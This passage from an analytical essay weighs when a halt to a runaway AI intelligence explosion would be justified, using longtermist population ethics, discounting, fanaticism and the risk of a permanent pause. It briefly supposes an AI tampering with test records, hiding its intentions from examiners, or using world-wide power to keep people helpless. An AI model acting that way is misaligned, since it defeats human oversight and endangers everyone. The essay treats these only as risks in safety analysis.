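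If only people alive today count, total war is 1 percent worse than the war with survivors. It would kill 83 million more people at today's population, which in the reference case lowers the threshold for a halt from 0.0348 to 0.0344 percent.

Most people, as Parfit expected, do not think extinction is uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that allows recovery. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found this when they surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. More people thought extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species instead of humans, or when told to consider the long-term consequences. Many people's first answer may therefore reflect the deaths they picture rather than a settled view that the future does not matter.

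People want governments to prevent extinction, but they rank it alongside health care, poverty and education. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a 2026 study, the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. The median participant said the chance would have to be about 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the very highest priority. That is far above any threshold for extinction in the reference case, but making something the highest priority is a much larger commitment for a society than spending 1 percent of a year's consumption on it.

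### How large the future could be

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the unused energy of stars. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion (10^13) stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay in settling it.

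The number is far larger if people could live as software. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. The supercluster could then hold 10^38 people at a time, and a second's delay would mean the loss of about 10^29 potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1 percent of that time. Bostrom adds that speed also matters for someone who counts only existing people, a problem he returned to in his 2026 paper.

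In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of today's actions is their effect on the far future. They take six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*.

| Where people live | How long civilisation lasts | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital people | 1 million years | 10^14 | 10^18 |
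| Solar system | 10 billion years | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar system, with digital people | 1 billion years | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10 trillion years | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The top row assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and that about 10 billion people live in each century. The other rows depend on space settlement or conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill know of no scientific obstacle to either, and think ruling them out would be overconfident.

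Greaves and MacAskill weight each scenario by its probability and add up the results, so the largest scenarios make up most of the total. A 0.01 percent chance of settling the Milky Way without digital people contributes 10^32 lives, while a 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24 lives, but they also test their argument on 10^18 and 10^14, in case readers distrust the more speculative scenarios.

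At 1 million dollars a life, the three estimates give these thresholds in the reference case.

| Expected future lives | Beliefs that would produce this number | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | People stay on Earth for a million years and never create digital people | 3 in 100 million |
| 10^18 | A 1 in 1 billion chance of settling the solar system | 3 in 1 trillion |
| 10^24 | A 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the solar system | 3 in 10^18 |

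Even the highest of these thresholds is about 12,000 times lower than the 0.034 percent threshold for people now alive. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should act on probabilities this small, however much is at stake. The figures also assume that the catastrophe destroys the value of all those lives, but a future run by AI might preserve some of it.

They also understate the cost of a halt, which stays at a trillion dollars while the stakes grow enormously. Suppose a one-year halt delays settling space by a year. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, however many people could live in it. The halt must remove more risk than that to be worthwhile, so the threshold cannot fall below about 3 in 1 billion.

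A halt might also use up money that would have made the future safer in other ways. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted work on AI safety and policy would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. They assume that the risk this century is 0.1 percent, which they call highly conservative, and that the money would remove 1 percent of it. A halt that took $1 billion away from such work would have to lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points to make up for it. That requires the probability of a runaway to be above about 0.003 percent, whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24.

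That estimate is not based on hard data, but the calculation shows why someone who counts huge numbers of future lives cannot treat a halt as almost free. If each future life matters a great deal, so does anything else a trillion dollars could do for the future.

### Why a dangerous future is worth less to save

These estimates assume that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens if later centuries are dangerous too. He starts with a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r.

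People enjoy the value of this century if they survive it, the value of the next if they survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot change later risks. The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving it rises by f × r. Those who survive get this century and the expected value of everything after it:

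v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Removing it completely is worth only one century. The starting level of risk cancels out because, in a more dangerous world, halving the risk removes more percentage points, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future.

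Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering it from 20 to 19 percent is worth 5 percent of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent is worth 50 percent of a century.

In the reference case, a halt lowers the risk from a runaway by 35 percentage points. If each later century carries risk r, surviving the runaway is worth v/r. The thresholds below assume 10 billion lives a century.

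| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected length of the future | Lives at stake | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 50 billion | 0.0057% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 3 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 10 trillion | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 100 trillion | 3 in 100 million |

If later centuries are as dangerous as in the top row, counting unborn people lowers the threshold only sixfold. The bottom row reproduces Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, 10^14 lives. Its risk of 0.01 percent a century is also Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. So even the estimate of 10^14 lives holds only if people nearly eliminate the dangers they create, which Ord thinks are about a thousand times greater than the natural ones.

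Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the related criticism that longtermists often treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in the risk over humanity's whole future, leaving out the other dangers that would remain. He also argues that they neglect how populations change. The Earth may be able to support 10 billion people for a million years, but richer societies tend to have fewer children, and the population may shrink long before it reaches any physical limit.

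Thorstad also modifies the simple model in ways that make the future more valuable. Reducing risk is worth more if each century has more people or better lives than the last. The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

| How value grows | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
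| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Value might grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction. Even then, a pessimist who expects a 20 percent risk every century should value the cut in risk at about 60 centuries, because people would probably die out before settling much of space.

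Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth adds the value of five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries. The returns increase as the world becomes safer. With a risk of one in six, the future is worth about six centuries, counting this one. Permanently halving the risk adds another six, and halving it again adds 12. The essay in The New York Review of Books treats this as perverse, because "the more we sacrifice, the more we become obliged to sacrifice". But the result is less strange if one considers a patient with two fatal diseases, who gains little from a cure for one until doctors can also cure the other.

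### Whether the danger will pass

A high risk now is consistent with an enormously valuable future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a time of perils, when a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to prevent this. If it survives long enough to learn how, it becomes much safer.

In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

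f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The part before S covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than one century's value. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With a risk of 20 percent during the time of perils, removing a tenth of this century's risk has the following value, again in centuries.

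| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The danger must therefore end soon, and the risk must then become very low. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, people will almost certainly die out before it ends, and making one century safer hardly changes that.

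Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety and finds none of them strong enough. One is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will develop virtues such as patience and unity, much as a child matures. Thorstad answers that unity alone could not make the world safe enough, even if it were complete. Several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so global unity would multiply the number of people whose safety they care about by at most 20.

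A second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under the right conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

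The third is settling other planets. This would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates those risks make up very little of the danger. A hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. People might be safer if they were spread over many star systems, but settling that widely is thousands of years away.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most for a halt, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, both stress how long the influence of superintelligence could last. The reply distinguishes dangers that recur, such as nuclear war, from those that people face only once, during a transition from one state of the world to another. Superintelligence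 could be the second kind. If people survive its arrival, the risk may not return, and a well-meaning AI with no serious rivals might protect them from all other dangers. The reply estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will make humanity safe for the long term.

That figure is a guess, but even a small chance of lasting safety keeps the expected number of future lives high. If surviving a runaway has a 5 percent chance of leading to a million safe years, and we count no future lives otherwise, the expected number is 5 trillion and the threshold is about 6 in 10 million. Thorstad's argument would bring the threshold close to its value when counting only people alive today only if someone were almost certain that the time of perils will not end.

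A protective AI that could prevent every later catastrophe would need lasting power over the whole world. If its goals were slightly different, it could use that power to keep people helpless forever.

### Giving less weight to later lives

Economists discount later benefits partly for reasons unrelated to the worth of future people. For example, people a century from now may be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less, or humanity may have died out by then. Philosophers mostly argue about pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight only because it comes later.

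At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life a century from now counts for 37 percent of a life today, and a life a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth. At 10 billion lives a century, a million years would contain 10^14 lives, which discounting reduces to the equivalent of about 10 billion lives today. Adding the 8.3 billion people now alive gives a threshold of about 0.016 percent, roughly half of what it is when only the living are counted.

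A larger future makes little difference at this discount rate unless it comes soon. If all 10^45 lives in the largest scenario took place 10,000 years from now, they would count for about as much as 60 lives today. Even expansion at the speed of light would not offset the discount, because the volume of settled space would grow only with the cube of time, while the discount compounds every year.

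Pure time preference is attractive mainly because it limits the sacrifices people alive today must make for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary valuations of life partly for the same reason.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reject pure time preference because the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Their position is persuasive because, at a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would count as worse than the deaths of 8.3 billion people 2,300 years from now, and few people would accept that. Caring more about one's own children and grandchildren seems reasonable, but it gives no reason to care less about strangers in the year 5000 than about strangers in the year 4000.

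Discounting for possible extinction is much easier to defend than pure time preference. Thorstad points out that people who expect high risk in every century can use it instead to keep the far future from dominating. A risk of 20 percent a century has about the same effect as a discount rate of 0.2 percent a year. A rate of 1 percent a year would require a 63 percent chance of extinction in every century. If an estimate of the number of future lives already allows for extinction, including it in the discount rate counts it twice.

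Nobody knows the yearly risk of extinction, and averaging the possible rates can mislead. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 percent, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the risk is at least ten times lower. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years at Stern's rate and about 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.018 percent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

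### Whether people who might never exist count

All of these calculations assume that bringing happy people into existence is good. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, considers whether this is true to be one of the questions that most affect how important it is to prevent extinction. There are several answers in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live and who they will be.

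On the **total view**, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. A happy life adds the same amount whether or not the person already exists. The view's main strength is that it explains why a painless end to humanity would be bad. In a talk, Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to have a very long life and that nobody lives after them. Nobody in the story loses anything, yet many people would think something had gone terribly wrong.

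The main difficulty is that, on the total view, enough extra people can make up for almost any loss in quality of life. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, begins with a familiar case in which faster population growth leads to more people who are all worse off. In a more extreme case, the total view favours 2 trillion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each, and so barely worth living, over 10 billion people whose lives are worth 100. Parfit (1984), in *Part four* of *Reasons and Persons*, named this the Repugnant Conclusion and did not find a satisfactory theory that avoided it. The problem matters for the largest estimates of future lives because they consist almost entirely of digital people, and nobody knows how good those people's lives would be.

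Someone could also accept that future people count but think each century adds less value than the one before. If each added half as much, the whole future would be worth twice as much as the first century. With 10 billion lives a century, the threshold would be 0.014 percent.

**Critical-level views** count a new life as an improvement only if it is better than a minimum set above the point where life is barely worth living. If the minimum is 20 units, a life worth 100 adds 80, and a life worth 1 subtracts 19. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding lives that are barely worth living makes the outcome worse.

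But it also implies, strangely, that creating a thousand people in misery would be better than creating a million people with mildly good lives, who would all be glad to be alive. The million, with lives worth 10 units each, would subtract 10 million units, while the thousand, at minus 100 each, would subtract only 120,000.

If future lives are worth 100 on average, this minimum hardly changes the case for a halt. It reduces D by a fifth and raises the threshold from about 2.9 to 3.6 in 100 million. If future lives are worth less than 20 on average, humanity's survival counts as a loss on this view. For a population as large as 10^14, that loss could easily outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive.

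On a **person-affecting view**, only harm to particular people counts. The argument for this view is that people who never exist do not miss the lives they might have had. Few people think that a couple who decide not to have children have wronged anyone. On this view, the threshold returns to 0.034 percent, or to the much higher figures that account for people who die waiting for cures.

The best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem. Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its soil and forests, which leaves people there much poorer two centuries later. The policy also changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so these poorer people would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy harms none of them, so the view gives no reason to object to it, even though the country could easily have had happier people instead.

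Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, tries to solve this by widening the view. On the wider view, coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. This gives a reason to prefer the happier population. But it also gives a reason to create happy people, so those who would never be born count again, and the threshold could fall as far as it does on the total view.

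Many people share the intuition that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, but that there is no duty to create someone whose life will be happy. This is called **the asymmetry**. One defense of it is that a miserable person could complain about having been born, whereas if a happy person is never born, no one exists to complain.

This view makes any large future look bad, because miserable lives count against it and happy lives count for nothing. Suppose that more than about 1 in 12,000 of 10^14 future lives would be miserable, and that each of these is as bad as one death today. Extinction would then prevent more harm than it caused. Some defenders answer that happy lives can make up for miserable ones in the same future without giving anyone a reason to create happy ones. That avoids the worst result, but it is hard to explain why happiness should count when it offsets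 misery but not when someone decides whether to create a happy life.

Some longtermists try to avoid the dispute by focusing on how good the future will be instead of how many people it will contain. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains that Greaves and MacAskill argue that people could improve well-being in a future that will have a large population anyway. The Global Priorities Institute's summary applies this to superintelligence. Building it with the right values would make a future with vast numbers of bad lives less likely, which someone can want without thinking that happy lives are worth creating.

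On this argument, people who accept the asymmetry have a strong reason to halt a runaway that might fill space with suffering minds. They have much less reason, beyond the deaths it would cause, to prevent one that would leave the universe empty. The argument also does not fully avoid the non-identity problem. Different AI systems would create different minds, so someone with a strict person-affecting view cannot say that any of those minds would have been better off if people had built a better AI.

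None of these views has won general agreement, so a decision-maker may have to act without knowing which is right. Suppose they give the total view a 1 percent chance of being right, and treat uncertainty about how many lives count like uncertainty about how many people would die. They would then count 1 percent of the estimated 10^14 future lives, or a trillion, and their threshold would be about 3 in a million. A little doubt about the person-affecting view would matter more than almost everything they believe about the harm to people now alive. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average moral theories like this, since the theories may have no common unit for measuring a loss.

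## When the loss is so large that any sign would justify a halt

Someone who expects 10^24 future lives would halt, in the reference case, whenever the chance of a runaway was above about 3 in 10^18. No evidence could bring the chance below that. Suppose they start at 1 percent and run a series of tests, each of which misses a real runaway one time in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the tests failed independently, sixteen clean results would bring the chance below the threshold. But a bug in shared software, or an AI that tampered with the records, could make every test miss the runaway. If the chance of this in a real runaway is even one in a million, the chance of a runaway stays above about 1 in 100 million however many tests come back clean, and that is more than 3 billion times the threshold.

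This person would halt whatever the tests showed, and would have the same reason not to restart the next day. Allowing for the later settlement of space raises the threshold only to about 3 in 1 billion, and no test result could bring the probability down that far. The rule for a halt is therefore not useful here, because its purpose is to tell people how strong the signs must be.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

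In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than the certainty of something modestly good, however tiny the chance. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with 2,000 dollars. The money would certainly prevent one death from malaria. It could instead pay for research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. That research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist. A donor who maximises expected value must choose the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

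Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

People can also reach the fanatical choice by steps that each seem sensible. In an example from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and lower the chance of winning by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and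 dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that they could have stopped with a better than 99 percent chance of ten billion years.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, and gives up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, and sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
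- It ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The rule for a halt is reckless when combined with an unlimited value for the future. Avoiding its conclusions requires either accepting a timid rule or giving up consistent rankings.

### What it costs to escape

One timid option is to put a limit on value. If no future could be worth more than 100 times the lives of everyone now alive, the threshold could never fall below about 3 in a million. But near the limit, a future with a billion times as many happy people would count as barely better, and someone who accepted the limit would refuse to take even a slight extra risk to get that future. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on badness is especially hard to believe, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many years of suffering have come before it.

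A limit on the total value of the world's history also makes distant events relevant to the decision. If many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, the total is already closer to the limit, so saving the future adds less. A decision-maker might therefore have to research ancient Egypt before deciding whether to halt.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism might choose the safe option even though they know that, whatever they learned about the history of ancient India, they would then choose the risky one. This looks irrational, because they already know which option the research would lead them to choose.

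Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind these arguments also conflict with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles do support it, but Russell finds every remaining consistent view very strange. The Egyptian and Indian examples therefore count against rejecting fanaticism, but they do not prove that fanaticism is true.

Another way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore very small probabilities. Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating them as zero however much is at stake, since people who always maximise expected value can be almost certain to end up poor or near death. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. Applying his cutoff to p × Δ, the chance that a halt prevents a catastrophe, would give a threshold of 0.029 percent, close to the figure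 for people now alive. A cutoff of one in a trillion would give a threshold of 3 in a trillion. The threshold depends almost entirely on the cutoff, and nobody has a good reason for choosing one cutoff over another.

People can also divide any risk into smaller ones. A 1 percent chance of a runaway can be split among a million ways it might begin, averaging 1 in 100 million each, and someone who ignored each of these would ignore the whole danger. More careful versions of the rule use the total chance of doing at least as badly as a given outcome. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either still leads to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Letting the cutoff vary with the situation does not help.

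Even a workable probability cutoff might leave most of the case for protecting the future intact. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in a Global Priorities Institute working paper that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Her claim is plausible for AI, because many forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe well above any reasonable cutoff. The cutoff does matter for someone who would halt even though they think a runaway is almost certainly not under way.

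Recklessness has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. That person would choose whichever action had the best chance of an infinite reward, regardless of the number of future lives at stake, and nobody knows whether that action is a halt.

### Infinite losses and the dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without counting vast numbers of future people. His "dismal theorem" shows that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even when extreme outcomes are very unlikely.

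The theorem assumes that people have only a limited record from which to estimate the chance of extreme outcomes, so they should expect that chance to fall slowly as the outcomes get worse. It also assumes that the value of each remaining dollar to people rises without limit as they become poorer.

Suppose each further halving of the world's consumption is a third as likely as the one before. Suppose also, as in Jones's model of safety spending, that a dollar matters four times as much to people who consume half as much. Each halving then adds 4/3 as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the previous one. The contributions keep growing, so the total is infinite, and people should be willing to give up almost everything they have now to be slightly less poor in the worst cases. If each halving were instead a tenth as likely as the last, the total would be finite. In Weitzman's model,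 the probabilities fall more slowly than in either example.

If the loss D is infinite, the threshold for a halt is zero, so any sign of a runaway explosion would justify one. Weitzman avoided an infinite loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid extinction, but the estimated loss then depends heavily on that minimum.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach ruin. Nordhaus thought the second assumption implausible, because it would commit people to spending 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. People accept small risks of death every day for much less.

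Nordhaus also ran a climate model with extreme inputs. It produced ruin only when strong warming and very high damage were combined with a failure by governments to respond. This part of the reply is weaker for a fast intelligence explosion, because governments might have no time to respond. The asteroid example is as strong for AI as for the climate, but it shows only that the conclusion is hard to accept, which defenders of fanaticism already admit.

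An infinite loss also makes the comparison behind the threshold impossible. In the reference case, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe remains even after a timely halt, so the expected loss is infinite with or without the halt, and the difference between the two is undefined.

### Counting existential risk on both sides

Someone who values the long-run future can avoid the tiny thresholds without adopting a limit or a cutoff. A halt might also put that future at risk, and the formula should count this risk alongside the halt's trillion-dollar cost.

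Let ε be the existential risk that a halt itself adds, whether or not a runaway is under way. It might come from lasting stagnation, from other dangers that AI would have helped to solve, or from a later and worse attempt to build superintelligence. A halt removes an expected loss of p × Δ × D and adds an expected loss of ε × D. If the money is negligible by comparison, the halt is worthwhile when

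p × Δ × D > ε × D.

D appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p* = ε / Δ.

If a halt adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk and Δ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.35, or about 0.29 percent. This threshold is the same whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^45.

| Existential risk added by a halt | Threshold if a halt removes 35 points of risk | If it removes 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
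| 0.001 points | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 points | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 points | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 point | 3% | 29% |
| 10 points | 29% | Never worthwhile |

The 0.29 percent is about eight times the reference threshold of 0.034 percent, so a longtermist who worries about stagnation may need stronger evidence before halting than someone who counts only the living and treats the trillion dollars as the whole cost. Giving more weight to the future makes both false alarms and missed detections worse.

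Probabilities near 0.3 percent are still hard to measure, but evidence can change people's estimates of them. With the same tests, one clean result would lower an initial estimate of 1 percent to below the threshold.

### When the size of the future does not cancel

The cancellation assumes that a takeover and a failed halt would destroy the same share of the future's value. Suppose a future run by AI systems would be nine-tenths as good as the one people would have made, while permanent stagnation would lose nearly all of the value. The takeover then destroys about a tenth as much value as stagnation, and the threshold rises tenfold, to 2.9 percent. If stagnation would lose a tenth of the value and the takeover all of it, the threshold falls to 0.029 percent.

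It also assumes the risks are the same in large futures as in small ones. A future of 10^24 lives requires space settlement or digital people. If those are possible, AI may also be unusually powerful, and a halt might reduce the risk by only 5 percentage points instead of 35. Nearly all the expected lives are in such worlds, so a longtermist should use the 5-point figure, which gives a threshold of 2 percent.

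If the loss is small enough, the money matters again. The full formula is

p* = ε / Δ + C / (Δ × D).

With ε at 0.1 percentage points, the two parts of the threshold are equal when D is $1 quadrillion. If D is $8.3 quadrillion and the added risk would also kill everyone alive, the threshold is about 0.32 percent, and most of it comes from ε. On a person-affecting view, though, ε should include only dangers to people now alive. Stagnation in the distant future would not harm them, but they might die waiting for cures.

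Finally, the formula gives little help if ε is close to zero. If a halt adds a risk of one in a trillion, the threshold is 3 in a trillion, which is as useless as before. The formula also does not settle the question for a committed fanatic, who can always imagine a smaller chance of an even larger future as a reason for or against halting. It helps people who put a finite value on the future and think that a halt carries a noticeable risk.

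### Whether a halt could become permanent

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 30, 2026) that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computing, which comes slowly, and on rising investment, which depends on investor confidence. A pause would frighten investors, and the money would be hard to bring back. Progress would then continue only as fast as chips improved.

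That is a good argument for expecting a long delay, but a much weaker one for expecting a permanent halt. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and returned both times. Investors would also know much more about what AI can do than they did then. And if chips keep improving, each new attempt to build superintelligence needs less investment.

Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026) had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of a very long halt was low. Grace compares people who fear it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that never creating smarter-than-human minds would be a great tragedy, but they think the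 real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* explains how a temporary halt could last without anyone intending it. Governments might require companies to prove that a new system is safe before they lift the ban. An AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies might be unable to prove this for decades or even centuries, and officials would keep extending the ban.

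This danger depends on the terms of the halt. A ban that expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it is less likely to last than one that ends only when someone proves a system safe. If talks on an international slowdown failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Such a halt could fail in many ways, but it is unlikely to last for centuries.

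Under the formula, if a halt has a 1 percent chance of lasting forever, and that would lose the whole future, the halt is worthwhile only when the chance of a runaway is above 2.9 percent. Once people know that a runaway is under way, the halt is worthwhile unless its chance of becoming permanent is above 35 percent. The essay's case against a halt is therefore much stronger when the evidence of a runaway is weak than when a runaway is plainly happening. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is also higher than the moderate risk that wolajacy has in mind.

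### Other dangers and a worse second attempt

A long delay could threaten the future even if it eventually ended, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity before it had AI that could have prevented them. If such dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a one-year halt adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, the figure used above. A 20-year AI winter would add about 2 points and raise the threshold to 5.7 percent, and a century would add 9.5 points and raise it to 27 percent. These figures assume that AI would otherwise have removed these dangers entirely, but it might make some of them worse.

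Companies might also restart from a more dangerous position. During a halt, chips could improve and data centres could multiply, and developers could use all that computing power as soon as the ban ended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities might then jump almost overnight, and that longer pauses would cause larger jumps. If this raised the risk of the later attempt from 20 to 21 percent, ε would be one percentage point, ten times the risk from a year of other dangers. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting the production of chips as well as their use.

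In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) worries most that an international halt would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up ground to authoritarian states. Either could do lasting damage if the people who gained power used advanced AI to keep it. Strengthening a halt makes this danger worse, because strict worldwide enforcement requires a powerful enforcer.

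Carlsmith still thinks that a wiser civilisation would restrain AI a good deal, even though this would delay its benefits and the protection it could offer against other dangers. Safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. He objects that people who oppose restraint, but admit that humanity might need it to survive, have no plan for surviving in that case.

His argument raises the possibility that ε is negative. If researchers use a halt to make AI safer, the halt could reduce existential risk even when it was a false alarm. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* balances this benefit against the other dangers that people face while they wait. In its example, the risk of deploying superintelligence falls by 10 percent a year and the other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if people wait until the deployment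 risk is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9 percent,

where 0.105 is the continuous rate that corresponds to a 10 percent yearly fall. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the first year of waiting removes 2 points and adds less than 0.1. The best wait is about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model, which counts only the life expectancy of people now alive.

With these inputs, a longtermist would halt even without any sign of a runaway, and wait until safety research had achieved most of what it could. Unlike in the original problem, the reason for halting is a 20 percent risk rather than a 1 in 10^18 chance, and evidence can change it. If safety research stalled without more capable systems to study, so that the risk fell by only 0.1 percent a year, it would be best not to wait at all.

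By the same model, the people who control AI may launch too early. Most of them probably care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. Someone who counted only their own life expectancy, as in Bostrom's basic model, would launch at a risk of about 19 percent, roughly 20 times the best level for humanity.

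## How much of the risk a timely halt would remove

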